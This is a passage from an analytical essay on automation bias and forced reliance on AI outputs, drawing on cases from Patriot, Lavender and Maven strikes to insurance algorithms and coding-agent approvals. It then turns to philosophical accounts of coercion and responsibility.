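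Jovchevski and colleagues are harsher on the Patriot operators. They write that the operators followed the system's classification although they had seen that it was unreliable and that some of its displays were wrong. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but it isn't enough for a crew to decide how to respond to one particular warning. Suppose they thought nine in ten such warnings were false. Firing would then have had a 90% chance of killing two friendly airmen, and holding fire a 10% chance of letting a missile through to their own position. Holding fire would probably have led to fewer deaths on average, but it is still a lot to ask of soldiers who have a minute to decide and believe they are the target.

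The crew that shot down the Tornado therefore seems to have been forced to rely on the system, at least by the time the warning appeared. The Army had more choice. Kahn and colleagues describe training that critics said drilled operators by rote instead of exercising their judgement. They also describe a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system, which its success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's displays, software and operating procedures did not suit the mission. The Navy gave people a larger part in identifying aircraft with the similar AEGIS system, so the Army could have done the same, though the USS Vincennes disaster shows that this would not have guaranteed a better result.

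### Lavender in Gaza

The evidence about Lavender, the Israeli system that identified suspected militants in Gaza, is more disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. Officers reportedly used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

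If this account is right, the check could hardly have worked. It would have caught a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man with the same name as a militant. More time would have helped only if the officers doing the check had used it to look at the intelligence behind each name.

The account also gives reason to doubt that the queue forced officers to be so quick. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 60 targets in 20 minutes. The number of approvals alone therefore does not explain the 20 seconds, though the officer presumably had other work, such as locating each person, and Abraham's sources said superiors kept demanding more targets. Abraham reported that the army had given officers general permission to adopt Lavender's lists without examining why the system had chosen each person. If so, the officers approved quickly because their commanders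 did not require more checking.

The Israeli military rejected this description. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to independently check that each target met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Later reporting also casts doubt on the first account. In a footnote to their paper on West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". They cite a December 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin of *The Washington Post*, and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders required under their rules of engagement. A footnote is weak evidence for settling the dispute, but the dispute matters because it affects what a more careful officer could have achieved. If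 commanders had decided to accept targets that were, say, 90% certain, an officer with a whole hour might still have found that a target met the standard and approved it.

Jovchevski and colleagues' view that the resulting deaths were not due to automation bias depends on the officers having had no time to check, and neither account establishes this. In the first, commanders did not require a proper check, and in the second, the officers may have made one. Without records of how long each approval took and what the officer opened before giving it, we can't tell whether individual officers were forced, negligent or simply following a permissive policy. On either account, their commanders could choose how much evidence to require.

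### Maven before the Iran war

The American equivalent is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone footage. It grew into the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir that puts intelligence from many sources on one map. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the journalist Katrina Manson says Maven's backers hoped it would make war faster and also more accurate, which would protect civilians.

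In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that AI had made strikes safer in Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's algorithms in December 2017. Civilian harm there increased. This is useful evidence against the claim that AI would make strikes safer, but it can't show that operators trusted the software too much, because the military keeps secret how many strikes the algorithms supported. The Trump administration had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased civilian harm with or without AI.

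Shabibi also describes one attack in more detail. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was watching the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm labourers and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said his friends were driving him home from work.

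The commander probably had minutes at most, since the vehicle was moving and his soldiers were close by. He could have sent a drone to look at it, but only by taking one away from the raid. If the vehicle had carried fighters, his soldiers might have died while he waited. This suggests that he was under real pressure, but not that he had no choice. He also seems to have been the one who judged the vehicle hostile, which is a separate step from detecting it. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so nobody outside it can tell what the commander saw or whether he had time to look again.

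### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. O'Connor's Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

Many people work on targets at the same time, and planners choose fixed sites such as bases well in advance, so a rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't mean that an officer has only 86 seconds for each. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials say that such sites come from a list the US military has built up over decades, and that military lawyers examine the list. People then review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

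Maven's time savings came mostly at an earlier stage. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports, citing officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry, that staff used to spend hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each served the operation, but that before the attack on Iran they did much of this in several minutes.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a bolder claim in a television interview that Democracy Now! replayed. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the 2026 Iran war one person planned twice as many in two weeks. The Iraq figures work out to 9 to 18 days of one person's work per target. If the person in the Iran war worked 12 hours a day, each target took about five minutes, the time the bank's analyst needs to check one login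 alert. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he may not have counted the work of confirming that each target was still a military site. If he did count it, the checks must have been very shallow.

Whatever the true figure, Iran did not impose it. American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which was a reason to strike many targets at once. But because the United States chose the date, it could have taken longer to finish the target list. Starting later would have had drawbacks, such as a greater chance that Iran would learn of the plan and move its weapons, though it could not have moved its buildings.

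O'Connor reports that former officials think the software largely worked as intended and that the people using it may be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, says that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nine months later the war continued. According to *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, a summary of the Newsweek analysis by the Iranian news agency ABNA, the American commander in the region told the Pentagon in July that his forces had largely run out of identified targets. This counts against the idea that speed was worth giving up almost any amount of checking, though only in hindsight. Nobody knows how many more American soldiers would have died if the first day had been slower.

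In March, Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House raised a related worry in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026). People still made the final decision to strike, but she feared that their role could become a formality as they had less time to reflect. A thousand strikes in a day are consistent with this fear but don't confirm it, since hundreds of people could each have checked a few targets carefully.

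In at least one case during the conflict, the Americans stopped in time. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how an AI system led analysts to believe that a Chinese commercial ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded it. A cargo ship takes days or weeks to reach port, so the Americans had far longer to reconsider than the commander at Barisha did. They still came close to a confrontation with China, so having time to check evidently does not ensure that anyone checks early.

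### The school in Minab

The worst known error of the campaign came on its first day. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

The Los Angeles Times gives the fullest account of the Pentagon investigators' findings. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017 new walls and entrances separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The military's main intelligence database still listed it as a Guard facility. An American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military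 reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

Staff then entered the site into Maven with the wrong classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing suggests its software was to blame.

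AI's role is less clear than that of the old data. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's model Claude, as part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a much smaller role, in which such models scan and summarise documents and are far from choosing targets. In March, his sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack the school. These accounts are compatible if people misclassified the building and Maven passed the mistake along more quickly, to staff who thought the system would have caught any mistake.

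Maven's record at recognising objects, which critics sometimes cite, has little bearing on Minab. Military Times reports Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. But the building at Minab was already in the database, so nobody needed software to detect it, and the mistake was about what the building was for.

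It is also unknown how carefully anyone reviewed the site. Commanders can ask for *target vetting*, an optional check on whether the intelligence about a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said skipping this check for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command did the vetting. Albergotti could not establish whether reviewers requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images. In March, members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target.

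The three questions still apply to this case, but the answers differ for the institution and for the people in it. The institution had years to correct the database, and it chose when to start the war. It could easily have checked the site, since the school had a website, and Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings found it. Refusing would have meant giving up one strike out of a thousand, on a building that could not move.

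If half an hour of searching was enough to discover that a site had become a school, checking 1,000 targets would take roughly 500 hours. Central Command used to have a team of ten people working to reduce harm to civilians, who could have done this in 50 hours each, little more than a working week. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced the team to one person, who would have needed about three months, so the military had created much of the shortage of checkers itself. The Los Angeles Times reports that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners decided not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. A review might not have caught the error, since earlier reviewers had missed it.

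An individual reviewer's position may have been different. Her screen would have shown a Guard facility with nothing to contradict it, because the decisive note was in another system. Albergotti writes that without comparing current satellite photographs with older ones, reviewers had little reason to doubt the label. This resembles Talbert's triage trap, except that the software lacked a fact about the target rather than another target. Her acceptance was close to forced if she had a few minutes and no instruction to look further, but closer to neglect if she had an afternoon and assumed that Maven had already checked. Investigators found that the order for an overwhelming assault compressed the time for finalising targets, which supports the first reading, and that some staff expected Maven to flag stale data, which supports the second, though both could be true of the same person.

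So the evidence shows neglect by the institution, but not yet whether any particular operator could have refused. In September, United Nations investigators said that American forces had not taken every feasible step to confirm that the target was a military site, and they considered this worse than negligence. They also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

The Pentagon has not released its own report, which might answer the questions about individuals. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had put off a standard intelligence review of the attack. In October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said the main investigation had been nearly complete for months and Hegseth's advisers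 planned to hold the report until after the elections on 3 November. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. According to ABNA, the Pentagon had not announced any results by late November, and that still appears to be the case at the start of December.

A defence bill from a committee of the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. But the House deadline would not start while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished.

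### When the pressure is a penalty

Some operators have plenty of time to check the output, and may be fairly sure that it is wrong, but they will suffer for saying so.

Judges who use risk scores are a mild example. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Gravett's 2023 article on artificial intelligence in the courts, which describes Canadian judges and lawyers who liked the protection such scores gave them. They had an obvious reason to want it. If a judge releases someone whom the software rated dangerous and he commits a violent crime, the public will hear about it, whereas if she keeps a harmless man in prison, nobody will ever know he was harmless.

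The risk to the judge also grows with every case. Suppose that 30% of the people whom a program rates as high-risk would reoffend. A judge who releases ten of them has about a 97% chance that at least one will do so:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

She may have been right to release all ten, given what she knew, and she will almost certainly have to defend herself anyway.

Judges under this pressure can still refuse, because they have the case file, can hear from both sides, and have the legal authority to disagree. American courts have used COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their likelihood of reoffending. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores at sentencing but not to let them determine the sentence. ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* describes a Wisconsin judge who, after seeing a man's high score, rejected a plea deal of a year in jail and sentenced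 him to two years in prison. At a later hearing, one of the program's creators testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS.

His reliance on the program looks more like neglect than compulsion, because he had time to ask what it was for before he passed the first sentence and would have faced no formal penalty for disagreeing with it.

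Judges can also reject software's advice. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants whom a risk tool rated low or moderate, and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found that judges changed their practice at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. They were mostly overriding advice to release people, and following that advice would have exposed them to blame. Their behaviour therefore fits the idea that judges follow a score more readily when it protects them.

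Physicians may have more to lose by refusing. NarxCare, American software, scores patients from their prescription records to help physicians and pharmacists judge the risk of opioid misuse. Giorgia Pozzi's 2023 paper on automated opioid risk scores discusses the pressure on physicians to comply with the scores, since one who prescribes against a high score may attract the attention of the authorities. A physician under investigation can lose her licence and livelihood.

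Yet a physician can often check the score by talking to the patient. In 2021, *Wired* reported that a woman in severe pain had lost her doctor because of a high score. Her score was probably high because vets had prescribed controlled drugs for her dogs and the records listed them under her name. A short conversation could have revealed this, and a note in her file would have given the doctor some protection. Dropping her without asking was neglect. It is harder to judge a physician who asks, believes the patient and still refuses the prescription because she fears an investigation. Whether that fear leaves her no real choice depends on how often the authorities actually pursue physicians who have documented their reasons, which an anecdote can't show.

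The clearest compulsion in any of these cases came from managers, not from time pressure or combat. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's predictions, and later within 1%. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal.

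For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An employee had slightly more freedom if managers applied the target to her whole caseload. With 50 such patients, the predictions total 1,000 days and the target allows ten more. Two patients who each need five extra days would use up all ten, and she would have to shorten someone else's stay to give a third patient more time.

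These employees had medical records and clinical training, so they could often tell when a prediction was wrong, but they could only occasionally act on that judgment without losing their jobs. If STAT's account is right, this is a clear case of forced reliance rather than trust. UnitedHealth disputes the wider criticism, saying that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that the company does not use it to decide what to cover.

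A lawsuit from the same year alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, on the grounds that patients who appealed against denials usually won. But the lawsuit also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those with the strongest cases are presumably the most likely to do so. Their success shows that some denials were wrong, but it is little evidence of how accurate the rest were. The argument that staff had no real choice doesn't depend on the error rate, because the target would have constrained them just as much if the algorithm had usually been right.

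### Approving what an agent wants to do

At the other extreme, many people who use AI agents chose the arrangement and can change it. A coding agent may ask its user for permission before editing a file or running a command. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests.

The 93% approval rate may reflect rubber-stamping, and Mitchell and colleagues' approval fatigue is a plausible explanation. But the rate might also be too low, because most requests are probably harmless. If only one in 500 would do damage, a supervisor who refused only those would approve 99.8% of requests. Which requests people refuse matters more than how many, because people who refused 7% at random would still approve a damaging request 93% of the time.

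Someone with one agent can often manage the load. If she gets 100 requests a day and needs half a minute to understand each, she can review them all in 50 minutes. With five agents she would need more than four hours, leaving little time for anything else. Surfing Complexity estimates that engineers at Anthropic could not even read everything Claude writes for them.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents suggests that experienced users still supervise them. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This could be a sensible use of limited attention if they notice trouble in time, but the interruption rate doesn't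 measure whether they do.

A freelance developer who approves everything from five agents could run two instead and lose only some output. If she lets through a command that deletes a client's data, she has been careless. An employee whose manager expects the output of five agents may have no acceptable way to slow down, and her position is closer to that of the insurer's staff. Both could appear in the statistics as users who approve 93% of requests.

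## When reliance is coerced, when it is justified, and who answers for errors

An employee whose manager expects the output of five AI agents could refuse and look for another job. In that sense she has a choice, and so does almost everyone who accepts a machine's output under pressure. Whether the pressure excuses her depends on what counts as forcing someone, which philosophers have argued about since antiquity.

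### What counts as force

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, calls an act compulsory when its cause lies outside the person and he contributes nothing to it, as when a wind carries him off. He then considers sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would ordinarily do this, but any sensible person would to save himself and his crew. Aristotle calls such acts "mixed" and thinks they are more like voluntary ones, because the person can do them or not, and they are worth choosing at the time.

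On this view, the bank's analyst accepts recommendations voluntarily, no matter how long her queue is. The nearest equivalent to Aristotle's wind is a system that acts unless somebody stops it. For example, if a Patriot battery in automatic mode fires before its operator can reach the controls, the operator has contributed nothing to the shot.

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti says a person acts non-voluntarily if she does something because she has no acceptable alternative. Colburn (2008) retells two of her examples in *The Concept of Voluntariness*. Daisy is free to leave her city and would like to, but she stays because it is surrounded by desert and the journey would kill her. She therefore stays non-voluntarily. Wendy isn't free to leave her city, because it has a fence she could never cross, but she stays voluntarily because her reason for staying is that she likes it there.

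The analyst is like Daisy because she could ignore her queue but might lose her job if she did. An analyst is like Wendy if she agrees with every recommendation and her software happens to have no button for rejecting them.

Whether someone is forced depends largely on what counts as an acceptable alternative. Olsaretti wants an objective standard, perhaps well-being, because otherwise people could escape responsibility by being fussy. Under a subjective standard, a guest who thought champagne the only acceptable drink would not be responsible for drinking it. Colburn adds that an option is unacceptable only if it involves a loss greater than anyone could reasonably expect the person to bear, not merely because another option is much better. So a bank that pays analysts a bonus for clearing the queue doesn't force them to skip checks, provided they can live decently without the bonus, but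 a bank that dismisses slow analysts might be forcing them to.

Whether a choice is forced also depends on what the person believes. Colburn imagines a robber who threatens two bank managers. Hilda opens the safe because she believes the gun is loaded, although it is empty. Grace faces a loaded gun but thinks it is empty, and she opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. Hilda acts non-voluntarily and Grace voluntarily, although only Grace was in real danger. Similarly, an analyst who expects to lose her job if she slows down is forced to keep clicking, even if her manager would have agreed to a shorter queue. Her employer could remove some of the pressure by telling staff what would happen if they asked for one.

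Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, accepts this point but rejects Colburn's claim that a choice is non-voluntary only if the alternative threatens serious harm to the person herself, or to people whose well-being she treats as her own. For Colburn, it isn't enough that the alternative would be wrong. Otherwise, he says, a strong swimmer who rescues a drowning baby because she could not decently walk past would be acting non-voluntarily and would deserve no praise. Olsaretti thinks the moral character of the options can matter.

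Suppose the analyst's job is safe, but customers will be open to theft if she doesn't reach their alerts. Colburn would probably say that she clicks voluntarily. Olsaretti's view seems closer to what people mean by "I had no choice", since the analyst can protect one customer only by exposing another. The disagreement may make little difference to blame, because Colburn allows that people can be excused for some things they do voluntarily.

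### Whether circumstances can coerce

According to Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion*, almost all theorists think that only people can coerce, so a desert can force someone to stay in her city but cannot coerce her. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to act because they thought a missile was approaching, but no superior was threatening them. By contrast, NaviHealth's managers reportedly threatened to discipline or fire staff who strayed from an algorithm's predictions.

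Some philosophers hold *moralised* accounts of coercion, on which a person coerces someone only by proposing something illegitimate, so not every threat is coercive. Kiener contrasts an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who threatens to dismiss an employee unless she does her job. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, describes two pharmacists who each ask a patient for $50 for medicine he urgently needs. One runs a private business and charges a fair price. The other works for a public service that should supply the medicine free, and wants a bribe. The patient has the same options in each case, but only the second pharmacist seems to coerce him, because the patient had a right to free medicine.

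By this standard, whether the insurer's managers coerced their staff depends on what they were entitled to demand. Employers are usually entitled to tell employees which tools to use, but it is much harder to defend dismissing someone because she gave a patient the care he needed. *Non-moralised* accounts of coercion don't depend on what the managers were entitled to demand. On Scott Anderson's account, for example, one person coerces another by using a large difference in power to limit what the other can do, whether or not this is wrong. If the reports are accurate, the managers coerced their staff in this sense.

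A threat can also look like a favour. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article began the modern debate, distinguished threats from offers by comparing them with what would otherwise happen. Suppose the bank promises not to discipline its analyst for falling behind if she uses a new "accept all" button. If the bank normally disciplines people who fall behind, this is an offer, because it leaves her better off than usual. But if the bank ought never to discipline people over an impossible queue, the same promise amounts to a threat to discipline her unless she stops checking. When what the bank usually does differs from what it ought to do, Nozick would compare the promise with whichever she prefers. She would presumably prefer never to face discipline over the queue, so he would call the promise a threat.

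Garnett adds that coercion can be bad for a person even if nobody wrongs her, because her will is subject to someone else's. An employee who spends her days following a timetable she thinks is mistaken has a worse working life, even if her employer is within its rights.

It can be hard to tell whether a constraint comes from people's choices or from circumstances. Critics of unrestrained capitalism, such as the philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Garnett cites, argue that people without property suffer considerable interference and so lack liberty. The length of the analyst's queue depends on the people who bought the program and hired only one analyst, though to her it may seem like something nobody chose. Her reliance would be forced even if a natural disaster had caused the backlog, but then there might be nobody to hold responsible.

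### Two questions about any acceptance

Whether an operator should have accepted an AI's output depends on whether the evidence supported relying on it and whether she had an acceptable alternative. Either can be true without the other, so there are four possible cases.

| | She had an acceptable alternative | She had none |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence supported relying** | An analyst with ten minutes per alert accepts forgotten-password alerts unchecked, because an audit found the program nearly always right about them. | An analyst with one minute per alert accepts the same kind of alert because of the same audit. |
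| **The evidence did not support relying** | An analyst closes an alert although her screen shows logins from Lagos and Oslo ten minutes apart, and she could pass it on with one click. | An insurer's employee ends a patient's stay on the predicted day, although his records show he cannot yet stand, because she would lose her job otherwise. |

The analyst with one minute per alert has as little choice as the insurer's employee, but this does no harm on the password alerts. A sensible analyst might accept the AI's verdicts on those even with more time. She has a much stronger complaint about the alerts where nobody has audited the AI.

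Even a very long queue doesn't force the analyst to close the Lagos and Oslo alert, because passing it on takes no longer. An operator's reliance can therefore be forced for some outputs and free for others in the same hour.

It is harder to say whether she was forced to accept the AI's verdict on any particular alert she never opened. She can check only 12 of the 60 alerts she gets each hour, but she chooses which ones, so she could have checked the one that turned out to be an intrusion instead of another. Her manager can fairly ask how she chose, and she has a good answer if she skipped the alerts where a check was worth least. He can't fairly ask why she skipped the intrusion if nothing about it stood out.

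It also matters who has the evidence. Suppose the bank never showed its audit to the analyst. Her managers would have good grounds for letting her accept password alerts, but she would only be guessing, and would have accepted just as many if the audit had gone badly. Customers would be as safe as if she had seen the audit, but she would deserve less credit for their safety.

### What she would do with more time

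One way to tell whether pressure explains why an operator accepted an output is to ask whether she would still accept it if she had plenty of time and faced no penalty for refusing. Under those conditions, the insurer's employee would presumably extend the patient's stay, so the threat to her job explains what she did. The analyst who relies on the audit would still close the password alerts.

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. He imagines that Jones has already decided to do something for his own reasons when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts only on his earlier decision, so Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. The queue therefore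 doesn't excuse an analyst who closes alerts without checking them for reasons of her own, even if it would have stopped her from checking them.

However, asking what someone would have done without the pressure gives the wrong answer in another of Frankfurt's cases. This time Jones has already decided to act, but the threat terrifies him so much that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. Frankfurt says he can hardly be responsible for the action, even though he would have done the same thing without the threat. An analyst could be in this position if she had planned to accept password alerts because of the audit, then heard that the bank was dismissing slow staff and clicked through them in a panic. To judge her fairly, we would have to know what motivated her at the time, and she may not be sure herself.

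Complacency is a more common problem for the test. The analyst at the quieter bank already has ten minutes per alert and doesn't use them, so she would give the same answer as the analyst who relies on an audit. The test can suggest that pressure didn't cause an acceptance, but it can't show that the operator had a good reason for it. For that, we have to find out whether anyone had audited the program and whether the operator knew the result.

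Pressure can also cause complacency. In the alien experiment, people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared. If the analyst has learned to click without reading during a year of one-minute alerts, she will probably keep doing so in a quiet week. The test would count her acceptance as free, although the bank's queue created the habit. The bank could learn more by comparing her with new analysts who have only had a short queue.

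### When force excuses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* distinguishes two ways coercion can reduce a person's responsibility. A coerced person has an *excuse* if she did not intend or could not control the harm she caused. She has a *justification* if what she did was permissible in the circumstances, even though she could foresee the harm. People under threat can often still think clearly and act deliberately, so most will need a justification rather than an excuse.

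A security analyst with more alerts than she can check usually has an excuse for missing some intrusions, provided she chooses sensibly which alerts to check. She then deserves no more blame than the sailors in Aristotle's example, who throw their cargo overboard in a storm to save the ship.

Whether a threat justifies giving in also depends on what the person does to others. Kiener points out that a threat to break someone's windows would not excuse that person for killing. Losing a job is much worse than losing windows, and the threat of it might justify the insurer's employee in ending a patient's stay a day earlier than she thinks best. It is much less clear that it would justify sending home a patient who lives alone and cannot stand. Her alternative, losing her job, is equally bad in both cases, so she may be forced in both on Olsaretti's definition, but whether she is to blame also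 depends on what happens to the patient.

A simple rule would permit people to give in whenever this causes less harm than refusing. According to the encyclopedia, this rule is intuitively plausible, but we reject it elsewhere. For example, we don't let anyone take a stranger's spare kidney to save another person's life. The encyclopedia also expresses doubt that any widely accepted principle of this kind covers every case.

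Some operators could say that refusing would have made no difference, but this is a weak defence if they could have objected in writing at little risk. The encyclopedia gives the example of a customer who walks out of a bar because the bouncer would otherwise carry her out. An operator whose supervisor reverses all her rejections might feel that rejecting is as pointless as refusing to leave the bar. But her rejection would leave a record of her objection that an auditor could find later.

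The rules for excusing people also affect how others treat them. The encyclopedia notes that someone thinking of coercing another person may respond to such rules, unlike the weather. If operators had to answer for every error, more of them might refuse impossible queues, which would make such queues harder for managers to impose. Excusing every error would make them easier to impose. But if the analyst can't afford to lose her job, blaming her is a poor way to restrain her manager, and holding the manager responsible would be more effective.

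### Responsibility for earlier choices

A freelance developer who runs more agents than he can follow has a poor excuse for what he misses, because he put himself in that position. Philosophers call this reasoning *tracing*, since responsibility for an act is traced back to an earlier choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a parent who neglected his children because he was in prison, where we may want to know why he was imprisoned before we excuse him.

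Colburn prefers to judge the two choices separately. He argues that a person who sincerely but mistakenly believes she has no acceptable alternative isn't responsible for acting on that belief, though we may blame her for not informing herself earlier if she could have.

Suppose two developers take the same risk by each starting five agents, but only one developer is unlucky and approves a command that deletes a client's data. If we judge their choices separately, as Colburn does, both made the same mistake when they started the agents and deserve the same blame for it. Tracing would also make the developer who approved the command responsible for the deletion. Judging the choices separately seems fairer to the developers, but somebody still has to pay for the lost data.

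The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes responsibility that makes a person open to praise or blame from *substantive responsibility*, which means that she can't complain about bearing the burdens of her choices. Colburn thinks this distinction is unclear. He notes that Scanlon says the sailors' decision to throw away the cargo is their own but that they are not blameworthy for it, which can be read in several ways. The distinction still helps in the developers' case. The unlucky developer may deserve no more blame than the other, but he should probably pay for the data because he took the risk for his own profit.

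Tracing counts against the analyst for taking the job only if that choice was freer and better informed than her later ones. She may have needed the money, and the bank may not have told her how many alerts to expect. Once she learns how many errors she is missing, she may still be unable to refuse the work. But telling her manager would usually be much less risky, so she is partly to blame if she says nothing.

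The errors are easier to trace to the people who set the pace. The bank's managers could have predicted that a single analyst would leave most of the alerts unchecked. They may say they had to stay within a budget, and the directors who set it may blame their competitors. Such excuses are generally weaker higher up the organisation, because people there had more time to decide and more options.

### The nearest person to blame

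In practice, investigators may blame the operator and look no further. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, analyses several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage, and argues that people may wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over the system's behaviour. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person in a *moral crumple zone* absorbs the blame. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, describes this as protecting the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

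Elish says this can happen accidentally or intentionally. At the bank, it could easily happen by accident. The record of a missed intrusion shows the analyst's approval but not the other 59 alerts she received that hour, so an investigator who relies on the record will find her name before anyone else's.

A Financial Times column, which The Straits Times published as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, warns that blaming whoever made the final decision may be unfair and may not lead to the right remedies. It mentions that Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get senior engineers' approval for AI-assisted changes.

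Whether a rule like this creates a moral crumple zone depends on the workload. Suppose a senior engineer has eight colleagues who each submit six changes a day, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. She would need 16 hours to review all 48, so in an eight-hour day she can review only 24. If she may hold back the rest, she is a real safeguard, and the company will see from the growing backlog that it needs more reviewers. But if the company expects her to approve all 48 the same day, she will have to sign off on 24 that she had no time to review.

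People can also use the idea of a moral crumple zone to excuse too much. The idea applies to people with limited control, but the analyst had all the control she needed over the Lagos and Oslo alert, so closing it looks like negligence. Jovchevski and colleagues say little about the ethics of such failures because they think Coco (2023) has already examined negligence in relation to weak automation bias and complacency.

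When operators have no time to catch errors, Jovchevski and colleagues attribute those errors to "wrongful use or malicious misuse", but they don't say who is guilty of it. The people who decided how to use the system are more likely to be guilty than operators who had no say. Those people can also be negligent. The bank's managers could have used a 25-hour audit to estimate roughly how often the program was wrong. If they could reasonably have ordered one and didn't, they were careless, even if the analyst worked carefully.

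Blaming the managers does not have to reduce the blame on her. If she ignored the evidence on her screen and they gave her more work than she could do properly, she and the managers may each be fully to blame for their part in the missed intrusion.

### Measuring the operator's share

Some engineers have nevertheless tried to measure a person's share of responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, test a measure of how much a person contributes to the decisions she makes with a system's help. For simple yes-or-no decisions, it is:

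share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the person's action and Y is the system's output. The *entropy* H(X) measures how uncertain an observer would be about her action, and H(X|Y) measures how uncertain the observer would remain after seeing the output. Her share is 1 if the output gives the observer no information about her action, and 0 if the observer can predict her action exactly from the output.

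Suppose the program recommends closing half of the alerts and passing on the other half, and the analyst always follows it. An observer who can't see the recommendations is as uncertain about each decision as about the toss of a fair coin, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once he sees the recommendation, he knows what she will do, so H(X|Y) is 0 and so is her share. If she instead overrides one in ten recommendations of each kind, H(X) is still 1 and the remaining uncertainty is:

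−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

Her share is now 0.47. It rises this much because an observer can't tell from the program's output which recommendations she will override.

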